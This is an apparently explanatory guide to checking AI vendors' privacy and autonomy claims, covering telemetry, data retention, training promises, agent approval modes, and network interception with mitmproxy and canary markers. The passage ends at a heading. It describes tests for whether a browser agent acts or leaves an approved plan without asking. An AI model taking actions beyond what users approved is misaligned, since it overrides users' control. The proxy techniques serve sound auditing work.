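# How to check the privacy and safety claims of AI products

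## What AI vendors promise and who can check it

Companies that sell AI products publish promises about how those products treat users' data and how far they act on their own. A chatbot vendor may promise on its privacy page to delete old conversations after 30 days. A code editor may have a setting that turns off telemetry, which is data about a program's use or state that the program sends to its maker or others and that the requested task doesn't require. The vendor of an assistant that can send email may promise that the assistant asks the user before sending. Users can test some of these promises on their own computers. Only the vendor, an auditor it lets in, or a court or regulator with the power to demand records can check promises about disks and procedures inside the vendor's data centers. Who can check a promise depends mostly on where the promised behavior takes place, so it helps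 to follow a single request from start to finish.

### The path of a request

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as reading files or running commands. The program runs on the programmer's laptop, but the model runs on a remote server. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, the program sends the server the prompt and any code the model needs to see. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, all prompts and model outputs travel over the network under TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The program also keeps a plain-text transcript of each session on the laptop, for 30 days by default.

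TLS stops an eavesdropper on the Wi-Fi network from reading a request, but the vendor must decrypt the request to answer it. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), an evaluation of eight techniques for protecting private details in such requests, therefore treats the laptop as trusted, but not the vendor or the company that rents computing power to the vendor. It assumes that vendors log requests, may keep them for training or debugging and may receive a subpoena, but do not single out a particular user. Decryption can also involve another company. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its regional US and EU addresses inside the chosen region.

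A vendor may keep some data after the server has answered a request. This is called retention, and it varies by feature even within one vendor. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of retained data for developers who build on its models. The first is abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses and which it keeps for up to 30 days by default. The second is application state, the data a feature must store to work. OpenAI retains neither for audio transcription, but it keeps a conversation that a developer stores through the conversations feature until someone deletes it.

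Third parties can receive data at several points. By default, Claude Code sends error reports to Sentry, an outside company. When a developer connects OpenAI's models to an outside tool, the tool operator's retention policy applies to the data the tool receives. On the web, third parties are often present before the user types anything, because chatbot sites embed the same analytics and advertising scripts as other commercial sites. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the web interfaces of 42 chatbots in May 2026 and found that 21 passed conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine passed on users' prompts word for word. This happened because tracking scripts routinely read a page's title, and many chatbots generate that title from what the user has just asked. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked conversation content, 11 also exposed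 the user's email address to trackers, so a tracker could link the question to a person. Outsiders could record this traffic because it goes straight from the browser to the tracker.

### Four kinds of claim

Most of what vendors promise falls into four kinds, each tied to a different stretch of that path.

AI vendors make claims about what data a product sends from the device, what data they store, and whether they later use stored data to train new models. Anthropic, for example, states that the operational metrics Claude Code sends include no code or file paths. Claims about storage usually state how many days the vendor keeps data. On training, OpenAI states that since March 2023 it has not trained on data from its developer interface unless the customer opts in.

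The fourth kind of promise covers what the product does without asking, and it matters more as products become able to change files, send messages and spend money. OpenAI's July 2025 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, promises that ChatGPT requests permission "before taking actions of consequence". In practice, when ChatGPT asks depends on the user's settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings ranging from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks even before it reads from a connected app, to "Allow all actions", under which supported actions need no further approval. A test of this promise is therefore meaningful only if the tester records the setting.

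Users easily mistake one kind of promise for another. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a July 2026 comparison of five coding agents by a company that sells AI monitoring tools, explains that code still leaves the user's machine and goes to the provider under "zero data retention", because the term covers only retention. OpenAI likewise keeps app permissions separate from its retention and training controls, so restricting one does not restrict the others. On Anthropic's consumer plans, however, allowing training also extends the retention period from 30 days to five years.

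### What a user can check at home

A local check is a test that users can run on their own device and connection, without the vendor's help. Users can record everything the program sends, because it has to leave their device. They can also check whether an agent asks before it acts, at least for the tasks and settings they try.

A user can test only part of a "no telemetry" claim. The code editor Zed, for example, has two kinds of telemetry. The program on the user's device sends usage metrics and crash reports, which the user can disable. Hosted services such as AI involve server-side telemetry and cannot function without it. A user can turn off the first kind, record the network traffic and check whether the reports stop. The second kind may add nothing to the recorded traffic, because the server can count and time requests that it has to receive anyway.

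Users cannot check a promise such as "deleted after 30 days", because deletion happens on the vendor's disks and the user's screen and network traffic look the same whether or not it takes place. In 2025, OpenAI's stated policy was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, unless it had a legal duty to keep them. A US court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers then ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers, but not to Enterprise and Edu customers or developers with a zero-retention agreement. When a Plus subscriber deleted a chat that summer, it disappeared from the account at once, but OpenAI kept the content in a separate store. The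 *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty as of September 26, 2025, but left the logs already preserved in place. The policy's exception covered this retention, and OpenAI told users about the order, but no check on their own devices would have shown them the change.

Promises about training are just as remote, because training too happens on the vendor's machines, after the data has arrived.

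### Why a recording can refute a promise but not prove it

Even where a local check works, it is better at disproving a claim than confirming it. For example, if a vendor claims that its program never uploads files the task does not need, one recording of such an upload refutes the claim, but a recording without one shows only that the program behaved as promised in that session.

Even hundreds of recorded sessions can miss a rare problem. Suppose a program uploads extra files in one session out of a hundred, at random. The chance that all *n* recorded sessions are clean is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 37% for 100 sessions and 5% for 300. A tester with 300 clean recordings could be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a hundred, but would know little about whether it is below one in ten thousand.

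That calculation is also too optimistic, because it treats each session as a random draw. Software behaves differently under particular conditions, and a tester who never meets those conditions can record clean sessions indefinitely. Claude Code's metrics and error reports are on by default for people who connect to Anthropic directly, and normally off for those who reach the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, so two careful testers could get opposite results on the same day. Results can also depend on the version. Since release 2.1.126, metrics are on by default for some of those cloud customers too, if the platform that runs the program sets a certain variable.

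Account type and region can have the same effect. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined nine chatbot services partly to learn how consent choices and subscription tiers change what third parties receive. Bekos and colleagues recorded from the eastern United States and accepted every cookie prompt, so their counts may not hold for a visitor in Europe who refuses. They also fault earlier studies for sending only one prompt, because some leaks, such as those of titles generated after the first prompt, appear only after several interactions.

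The hardest condition to test for is a remote setting, which lets a vendor change what an installed program does from its own server, without an update. Arize reports that the coding agent Grok Build stopped uploading users' repositories in July 2026, although the program on their machines had not changed. A vendor could turn uploads on the same way, and an earlier recording that showed no uploads would not reveal the change.

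Recorded behavior refutes a vendor's claim only if it contradicts what the vendor actually promised. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that disables "nonessential traffic". A user who turns it on, asks the agent to open a web page and records the connection will still see the program send the website's name to Anthropic, to check it against a list of unsafe sites. Anthropic documents this check, states that the general setting does not affect it, and provides a separate way to turn it off, so the recording is accurate but does not refute Anthropic's claim.

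### Four methods, and two meanings of attestation

Four methods of checking come up repeatedly, and they differ in how much they ask the user to take on trust.

The easiest check is to read the logs that the product provides. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export Claude Code's usage events to their own systems and labels lines about its own telemetry in the debug log. But the vendor's software writes these records and may leave things out.

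Network monitoring records what a device transmits. It usually relies on an interception proxy, a program placed between an application and the internet that decrypts the traffic with the device owner's consent. This method does not depend on the vendor's description of the product, but it cannot show what happens to the data after it reaches the server.

A reproducible build compiles source code so that anyone who repeats the process gets a bit-for-bit identical program, according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*. If a vendor publishes its code and an outsider's build matches the official download, people who study the code are studying the program that users run.

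Third-party attestation can give users evidence about the parts of their data's path that they cannot see, such as servers and storage. Users have to trust the person or system that provides this evidence.

The word "attestation" has two meanings, one from computer security and one from accounting. In computer security, remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the software a distant machine has loaded. The IETF, which sets internet standards, defines three roles in *RFC 9334*. An Attester produces evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. In one example, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a computer not known to be in a good state. Apple applied the idea to AI with Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, and *The Proxy Knows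 Too Much* (2026) proposes it for the routers that relay requests to language models.

An accountant's attestation is a professional opinion. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, covers engagements in which a certified public accountant reports on a subject, or on an assertion about it, that another party is responsible for. In an examination, the accountant seeks "a high but not absolute level of assurance" and gives an opinion on whether the information meets set criteria in all material respects, according to CAQ (2022), a US association for the auditing profession. A review is less thorough and gives only limited assurance.

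A hardware attestation can show that a server loaded a particular program, but someone has to read the code to find out whether that program deletes anything. An accountant can check whether employees follow a deletion procedure, but customers then depend on the accountant's competence and the scope of the engagement. When a vendor calls its service "attested", a buyer should first ask whether it means attestation by hardware or by an accountant.

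### Verifiable claims as an idea

Much of this thinking about AI goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. By then, AI companies had adopted many ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. To address this, the report proposed verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that people can judge as more or less likely to be true using "evidence and arguments". This definition doesn't require proof, so clean recordings count as evidence even though they can't establish that a claim is true.

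One of the opening questions in a report by Brundage and colleagues comes from a user who wants to translate sensitive documents by machine and wonders whether the promised privacy is real. They sorted possible ways to answer such questions into institutional mechanisms such as outside audits, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as secure processors. They also observed that people who shared data with another party had no technical means of enforcing conditions on its use and had to trust the recipient. As an example of an attempt to change that, they cited Google's Project Oak, which combined open-source code with remote attestation. They acknowledged that not every important claim can be verified, and criticized many claims about AI as too vague to assess.

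Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of leading AI companies still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They propose four levels of assurance for audits with deeper access, but judge the top two not yet feasible. One of these is the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change.

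*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI systems in use, and found that the technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial production. But those fifteen are ready only if the deployer, the company that runs the model for its users, cooperates, and the deployer is often the vendor whose promises are being checked.

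## Turning a promise into a testable statement

Before recording any traffic, a tester needs to decide what result would count against the vendor. The wording of most promises makes this harder than it sounds. "We respect your privacy" rules nothing out, and even "no telemetry" leaves open which program, which data and which settings the vendor means. The first step of any check is therefore to rewrite the promise as a statement that an observation could contradict. For promises about data, this template works:

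> When someone uses *product and version* on *account type* with *settings*, no *kind of data* reaches (or stays at) *destination* during *period*, except *exceptions*. The claim is false if *observation*.

For a promise about actions, the tester names the kind of action instead of the data, and the website, file or account the action affects instead of the destination.

The tester should fill the blanks from the vendor's documents. If the documents don't fill a blank, the tester has to choose an interpretation and write it down before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever one fits the result. The blank is also worth reporting, since the vendor has made no commitment there.

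### "No telemetry"

The Theia IDE is an open-source code editor built on a platform that other companies use for their own tools. Eclipse Theia's *Data Usage and Telemetry in Theia*, last updated on October 12, 2026, makes the unusually strong promise that the editor has no component that reports user activity, project details or code, and that no setting or hidden switch could turn such reporting on. Since version 1.74, the platform has included a framework for handling telemetry events inside an application, but the developers don't supply a destination for those events.

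Because this promise is about what the program contains, either a reporting component in the source code or a record of the program sending a report would refute it. But the editor does use the network for other purposes. It may contact its download servers to look for updates, and Open VSX, a public registry of extensions, to look for newer versions of installed extensions. The extension check may include metadata about extensions that did not come from Open VSX, such as a company's internal ones. Installed extensions may also send reports to their own vendors. Theia passes them the user's telemetry preference, which is off by default, but cannot inspect or restrict what they send. The AI features are opt-in and send data to the provider the user chooses.

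With the blanks filled, the claim becomes: "During a two-hour session, a fresh copy of this version of the Theia IDE, with no added extensions and the AI features off, makes no connections except update checks to its download servers and Open VSX." A connection to any other host, or an update check that contained code, would refute it. The claim does not cover products that other companies build on the platform, because those companies can add their own destinations.

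Where Claude Code's metrics are on by default, the promise to test is that a particular switch stops a particular kind of traffic. As of May 2026, Anthropic documented these switches:

| Setting | What it turns off |
|---|---|
| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | Usage metrics sent to Anthropic, and the surveys that ask how a session is going |
| `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` | Error reports sent to Sentry |
| `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` | The feedback command, which sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code |
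| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` | The session surveys only |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` | All of the above |
| `skipWebFetchPreflight` | The check that sends Anthropic a website's name before Claude Code opens a page |

A tester who sets only the first of these and then records a connection to Sentry has not shown that Anthropic broke a promise. None of the switches stops prompts and code from going to the model. The tester also has to record how they answer pop-ups, because after a survey Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the session transcript, and answering "Yes" uploads the raw session log with any source code in it.

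A tester can check whether the switch for the website check works by doing a control run, which repeats the test with only the switch changed. But Claude Code stores the result for each website for five minutes. If the tester opens a page with the check on, turns it off and opens the same page a minute later, the request might be missing because of the stored result rather than the switch. The tester can avoid this by using a different website for each run or waiting more than five minutes between runs.

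The destination and date also matter. In August 2025, Anthropic documented the same `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` setting, but at the time the metrics went to Statsig, an outside analytics service. A tester who relied on that documentation in 2026 and watched only for connections to Statsig could see none and wrongly conclude that the metrics had stopped.

Other vendors' wording needs the same scrutiny. dbt Labs' *dbt Wizard CLI data use and telemetry* lists three ways to opt out of telemetry in a command-line AI agent. Each stops telemetry from the "client", the program on the user's machine, but as with Zed, the wording doesn't cover what the servers record. The telemetry page for Cline, a coding agent, includes the line "Code never leaves your machine". This may well be true of telemetry, but it would be false of the whole product once a user asked a remote model to edit a file.

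### "Asks before acting"

Claude in Chrome lets Anthropic's model Claude click, type and navigate on websites for the user. Its "Manually approve" mode used to be called "Ask before acting". According to the list of modes in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of November 12, 2026, Claude in this mode "pauses and asks for approval before each action".

According to a later part of the same page, the meaning depends on which side panel the user has. In the newer panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork product, Claude asks before each action. In the classic panel, which Enterprise customers keep until an owner enables the new one, Claude first proposes a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves, Claude works independently within the plan but still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

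To test the first reading, the tester could ask Claude to fill in and submit a form on a harmless website, choosing "Allow this time only" at every prompt, because "Allow all for this website" gives Claude permission to stop asking. If Claude clicks or types anything without first getting approval, the claim is false. The tester also has to decide whether scrolling or reading a page counts as an action, because Anthropic does not define the term in the guide.

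In the classic panel, the same unprompted clicks would match what Anthropic describes, so a recording of one approval followed by ten clicks on an approved site passes there but fails in the other panel. A test of the classic panel has to give Claude a reason to leave the plan. For example, the tester could approve a plan that lists one website and set a task whose answer is on another. If Claude opens the unlisted site without asking, the claim fails.

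Earlier versions of the wording could easily have led two testers to disagree. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* gave only the plan reading. Under "Ask before acting", the user approved a plan and Claude would "execute the entire workflow independently", apart from certain high-risk actions. By August 2, Anthropic had renamed the mode and included both readings under the new name, without saying which panel either applied to. By August 30, it had separated them.

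The August 30 version also stated that the Cowork panel starts in "Automatically approve", in which Claude keeps working, checks its own actions for safety and asks only when it judges that it needs to. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people who want to review every action to switch to "Manually approve". Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says the panel keeps that choice for later sessions, so a tester should write down the mode shown on the screen and not assume the default.

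At the end of August, Anthropic's rules barred Claude from permanently deleting emails or files, even with the user's permission. By November 12, Anthropic had changed the rules to allow it with explicit permission. If Claude had permanently deleted a test email after the user approved, it would have broken the August promise but not the November one.

Two statements in the November guide still conflict. In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude "doesn't pause to ask", but permanent deletion needs explicit permission "regardless of your permission mode". I expect most users will rely on the stricter statement, so a tester should test that one and quote it with the result.

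### "Zero data retention"

A recording of a prompt being sent to the vendor is not evidence against a promise of zero data retention. Three separate questions apply once the prompt arrives: whether the vendor stores it after answering, whether employees can read it, and whether the vendor trains on it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request, that its staff cannot review them, and that it does not train on enterprise customers' data unless those customers opt in. The same questions need to be kept separate when checking xAI's privacy settings for Grok Build.

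A vendor can keep one of these promises without making the others, so a promise that nobody reads the prompts does not imply that nobody stores them. For example, OpenAI may, with written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer. Under one replacement arrangement, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires review. Under another, OpenAI may both store and review content that its automated systems flag.

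The exceptions usually take up more space than the promise. Anthropic's *API and data retention* (as of December 4, 2026) states the core of the older arrangement, "Legacy ZDR", in one sentence: Anthropic does not store prompts or responses at rest after it returns the response. Most of the rest describes what that promise does not cover.

Account type is one limit. The arrangement excludes consumer plans and anything a developer does in Anthropic's web console. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has a separate arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, it covers only sessions in which the developer logs in to the organization that has it enabled, so it does not cover sessions on the same laptop under a personal account.

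Zero retention also depends on which features a customer uses. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. It warns customers not to rely on its servers to block these features. Recent versions of its web search tool use code execution by default, so zero retention doesn't cover them unless the developer changes a setting. An organization could therefore use a feature that isn't covered without seeing an error message.

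Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for the Fable models, but Anthropic may withdraw it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read the retained data by default. A small group of reviewers can read it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

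Some exceptions apply to everyone. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and may keep data longer where the law requires it. As of June 2026, Anthropic also retained the results of its safety classifiers, the automated systems that do the flagging. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention.

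*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic launched in public beta in November. Conversations go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys, and automated systems search them for misuse. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review them, and nobody trains models on them. Anthropic calls this zero data retention as well, but specifies that "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. A customer who needs no copy to exist anywhere would have to ask for a different arrangement.

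A testable version of the promise for the older arrangement might read: "When a developer in an organization with Legacy ZDR sends a text prompt to a model that is not a Covered Model, using only eligible features, Anthropic has no copy of the prompt or response a day later, unless its systems flagged the conversation or the law required it to keep a copy." A copy on Anthropic's disks that neither exception covers would refute this, but the customer cannot inspect those disks.

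Customers can sometimes test part of such a promise. OpenAI states that, under zero retention, its servers ignore a developer's request to store a response. A developer could make that request, note the response's identifier and try to retrieve the response an hour later. If the server returns it, either the promise is false or the account does not have zero retention. An error message shows only that the developer cannot retrieve the response.

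### Saving the claim and identifying the program

The terms behind a claim can change within weeks. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic offered developers one arrangement called zero data retention. By December 4, it had renamed that arrangement "Legacy" and added a second. Anyone who tests a claim should therefore save a copy of it on the day of the test, along with the linked pages that contain the exceptions. A copy in a public web archive is better evidence than a file on the tester's disk, because its date comes from the archive rather than the tester.

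The tester should also record exactly which program they tested. A version number helps, but a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, is more precise because it changes if any part of the file changes. The command to compute one is `shasum -a 256` on a Mac, `sha256sum` on Linux and `Get-FileHash` on Windows, followed by the file's name. Many programs update themselves, so it helps to compute the hash before and after the test. Matching hashes show that the file stayed the same, but the vendor may still have changed a remote setting or the model on its server, so the notes should also include the time, account type and region.

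| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends no telemetry | A recorded report that no stated exception covers | A user; for open-source programs, also anyone who finds the reporting code |
| A switch stops one kind of traffic | The same traffic with the switch set | A user |
| The agent asks before each action | An action without an approval before it, in the stated mode | A user |
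| The agent stays within an approved plan | A visit to an unlisted website without a new request | A user |
| The vendor does not keep the data | A copy on the vendor's storage after the deadline, with no exception that applies | The vendor, an auditor with access, a court or a regulator; a user only if the service returns the data |
| No employee reads the data | A record of access outside the stated exceptions | The vendor, an auditor, a court or a regulator; some customers, through access logs the vendor provides |
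| The vendor does not train on the data | The customer's data in a training set without consent | The vendor, an auditor, a court or a regulator |

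## Recording what a program sends over the network

Anyone who controls a computer can record what the programs on it send. The tools are free, and most of the work is planning the runs so that the results are informative.

### Destinations, byte counts and contents

A tester can list the destinations a program contacts, count the bytes it sends or read the contents.

Listing the servers a program is connected to takes minutes. West's *How to audit what your IDE extension actually sends to the cloud* explains that on a Mac or Linux machine, the command `lsof -i -P -n` shows which program owns each open connection. But it shows only the connections open at that moment, and it gives numeric addresses, which may not identify a service. For example, Unit 221B's *Unveiling Trae*, a March 2025 analysis of a code editor from TikTok's owner ByteDance, includes a log in which the editor's telemetry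 host and its main service have the same address. Host names are more informative, but one host can serve several purposes; the code editor Cursor sends prompts, project files and telemetry largely through the same two hosts.

Counting bytes also works without decryption, and it is good at exposing large uploads. If a user asks an agent to reply "OK" and the computer then sends 300 MB, the prompt can't account for it. Traffic patterns can support finer inferences. For example, *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, shows bursts near the start of each action an agent takes. But according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), using such patterns requires training a model for each agent and provider, and the results are only probabilistic. Byte counts are also little help in finding small leaks, since a password adds almost nothing to the total.

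Only the contents of the traffic show whether a particular file or identifier left the machine. Reading them requires an interception proxy, which takes longer to set up and doesn't work with every program. The list of destinations and the byte counts are still worth keeping because they can reveal traffic that the proxy missed.

### Preparing the machine and the project

The test should run on a machine that does nothing else. A virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, is convenient because the tester can save its state and restore it before each run.

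Even on a clean machine, the operating system sends data of its own. *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) describes a Windows component that recognizes coding agents by file names such as `claude.exe` and queues a record of their use for upload. Microsoft classes the record as optional diagnostic data, which users can turn off. The researcher tested only one virtual machine, but the finding means that starting an agent could cause traffic unrelated to the agent's vendor.

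The project should contain no real code or passwords. The tester plants canaries in it, which are unique, harmless markers such as `CANARY-7K2QX9` whose appearance elsewhere proves where the data went. Each location needs a different marker:

| Location of the marker | What its appearance in the traffic means |
|---|---|
| A file the task requires | Expected with a remote model; confirms that the search works |
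| A file the task doesn't require | The program sent more than the task needed |
| A fake `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords | The program sends secrets without removing them |
| A file saved in the project's Git history and then deleted | The program sent old versions of the project |
| A file outside the project folder | The program read beyond the project |

### Opening the encrypted traffic

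When a program opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate with its name and a certificate authority's signature. The device has a list of trusted authorities, and most programs accept any valid certificate that one of them has signed. Interception is possible because the device's owner can add an authority to the list.

The free proxy mitmproxy creates its own certificate authority, which the tester installs on the test machine. When a program requests a connection to a server, the proxy replies as if it had passed the request on. The program begins the encrypted session and names the host it wants. The proxy pauses that session, connects to the real server, copies the names from the server's certificate into a new certificate and signs it with its own authority. The program accepts the new certificate. The proxy now has one encrypted connection to the program and another to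 the server, and it can read everything that passes between them.

A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can't decrypt the traffic this way, because the stranger's certificate authority isn't on the device's list of trusted authorities. But anyone who obtained the proxy's signing key could impersonate any website to the test machine. West therefore advises testers to install the certificate only on a throwaway machine and to remove it afterwards.

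The traffic also has to reach the proxy. Many command-line tools use the proxy set in the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable, and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` can be set to make tools built on Node.js trust the proxy's certificate. mitmproxy's *Getting Started* suggests visiting `mitm.it` to check the connection and install the certificate, then visiting an encrypted site to check that its contents are readable.

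These checks cover the browser, and an AI product may behave differently. Chaser Systems' *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, a 2025 study of seven coding agents, found that some parts of an editor used its proxy settings and others did not. The company switched to a transparent proxy, which redirects traffic at the network level regardless of the program's settings. According to mitmproxy's *Transparent Proxying*, the tool's newer WireGuard and local capture modes do the same with less setup.

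### The runs and the search

The command `mitmdump -w task.flow` saves all the traffic that passes through the proxy. With a separate file for each run, the order is:

1. Record the machine for ten minutes before installing the program, to learn what the operating system sends.
2. Install the program, sign in and leave it open but unused for at least half an hour. This is the idle baseline.
3. Give it a normal task from a written script, and keep recording after the task ends and through a restart.
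4. Reset the machine and repeat the same task with the same settings.
5. Reset again, change one privacy setting, restart the program and repeat the task. Do this for each setting.

The fourth step shows how much traffic differs between two runs under identical conditions. A language model may read three files on one run and five on the next, so a modest change in traffic after a setting changes may not be caused by the setting. A type of request that appears in every run with the setting on and in none with it off is much better evidence of an effect.

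The tester then searches each file for the marker. The command `mitmdump -nr task.flow "~bq CANARY-7K2QX9"` lists the requests that contain it in their body, the main part of a message. The tester also searches the headers and web addresses, because they often contain identifiers. Unit 221B found that Trae put a permanent machine identifier in the address of a configuration request that had no body. West's script for saving traffic skips requests without a body, so it would have missed this one.

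A search that finds no markers is informative only if it could have found one that was sent. If the search also doesn't find the marker from the file the task required, the program may have encoded its messages. Base64, a common encoding, turns a marker into one of three strings depending on its position, so the tester has to search for all three. Git compresses a project's history, so a marker in an uploaded history won't appear in a plain text search until the tester unpacks the upload.

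### How a recording misleads

The most dangerous recording errors miss traffic without leaving any sign of it. In July 2026, cereblab retracted an early conclusion that large uploads had failed (*What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*, 2026). The measurement had covered only one process and missed both a separate uploader and transfers that went straight to cloud storage. Measuring the whole virtual machine's traffic shows whether other processes sent data. If the machine sent 400 MB and the program's main process sent 2 MB, another process sent the rest.

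Watching only the vendor's own host can also miss uploads. ZCode is a coding app from the Chinese company Zhipu. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) concludes from the app's code and local files that it requested upload credentials from a Zhipu server, then sent an archive of the user's project directly to Alibaba's cloud storage. A recording would show a small exchange with the vendor followed by a large upload to a host with an unrelated name. Zhipu later said it had removed the upload paths, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

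Some programs bypass the proxy and others reject its certificate, and Vuorinen (2022) describes both problems on phones. A program that bypasses the proxy works normally, but the proxy shows nothing. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* advises checking whether the event log contains any "client connect" messages. If a program accepts only a certificate its developers chose in advance (certificate pinning), the proxy logs failed connections and the feature usually stops working. According to Vuorinen, correct pinning is hard to get around on an iPhone, so a tester may be able to record only destinations and byte counts.

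Even after the proxy has removed the TLS encryption, the body may be unreadable. Cursor uses a compact binary format called Protobuf, and Chaser Systems could make out only parts of its messages. ZCode encrypted each archive with a fresh key, then encrypted that key so that only Zhipu's server could recover it. A large body with no readable text is a sign of this kind of encryption. To find out roughly what is in it, the tester can do a control run by adding a 50 MB file of random data, which hardly compresses, and repeating the task. If the upload grows by about 50 MB, it almost certainly includes that file.

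Programs can also send data long after the activity that produced it. On ferstar's computer, ZCode had failed 564 times to upload one 313 MB archive, which was still waiting for the next attempt. *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, a Chinese news analysis by 林 and 郑, reports that ZCode built a new archive half an hour after ferstar deleted the first. A recording that stopped when the task ended could have missed the upload. Signs of a delay include a growing folder of waiting files and a burst of traffic after a restart or a lost connection.

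A test can also be too short. One agent in the Chaser Systems study sent six batches of telemetry in 30 minutes, so a two-minute recording would probably have caught none of them. A tester can check for this by doubling the length of the run. If new hosts or new types of request appear, the shorter run wasn't long enough.

### Seven coding agents in 2025

Chaser Systems, which sells a network firewall, ran its study between July and September 2025. Lucas Pye, who did the testing, ran each agent in a sandbox on Linux. He ran the proxy and the name lookups in two other sandboxes, so that no other program's traffic got into the recording.

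Each run began with a small Flappy Bird game written in Python. Pye cleared the editor's settings and caches, asked the agent to explore the project, accepted some automatic completions and had the agent build a leaderboard that used a database. The agent then committed the code, ran tests, uploaded the report to a public file host and tried to read cloud credentials. Where possible, Pye did these steps with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but its hosts blocked.

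| Agent | Telemetry when on | After opting out | With telemetry hosts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junie (in PyCharm) | 6 requests in 30 minutes, several over 20 KB | None reported | Worked normally |
| Gemini CLI | 8 requests | None reported | Over 100 more requests, with about 150 times as much attempted data |
| Codex CLI | Little beyond a session ID and version number | No setting found | Not tested |
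| Claude Code | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB | None reported | Worked normally, but sent many more empty requests to Anthropic |
| Zed | About 5 requests per run | None reported if set before the first launch | Worked normally |
| Copilot (in VS Code) | About 260 requests to four hosts | Requests to three hosts continued | Worked normally, with far fewer telemetry requests |
| Cursor | Many types of report to four hosts | No setting found; Privacy Mode made no difference | Not tested |

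Copilot is the clearest example of a product whose "off" setting did less than its name suggests. With VS Code's telemetry level set to "off", Pye still recorded six requests to two GitHub telemetry hosts. Their bodies were empty, but their headers carried a client identifier and version numbers, so GitHub could have learned that a particular installation was in use. Requests to a third host, run by Microsoft, seemed unaffected by the setting. The setting did stop the detailed usage events, but the claim that it stops all telemetry is false.

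The Zed result depended on when Pye turned telemetry off. When Pye did so on the welcome screens instead of in a settings file beforehand, Zed had already sent one report that someone had opened the app for the first time. A tester who started recording after the setup would have missed that report.

Telemetry was also a small part of what left the machine. Most of the agents sent the whole conversation again with each request, so growing requests are not evidence of a hidden upload. Zed's requests, for example, grew from about 50 KB to over 200 KB in a run. Its autocomplete also sent the open file every few characters typed. Cursor uploaded full project files in both of its modes, so Privacy Mode could limit what Cursor did with the files but not whether it received them.

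The totals are a poor way to rank the agents, because Pye used different models and subscription plans and sometimes ran a condition only once. The versions Pye tested are also more than a year old, and Anthropic has since stopped sending Claude Code's metrics to the host Pye blocked. Zed still documents the two settings Pye used, so anyone could repeat that test unchanged. Rafael (2026), in *I put GitHub Copilot Behind a MITM Proxy. Here's What I found*, intercepted Copilot's traffic again in August 2026, which suggests that the method still works on it.

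### Trae's telemetry switch

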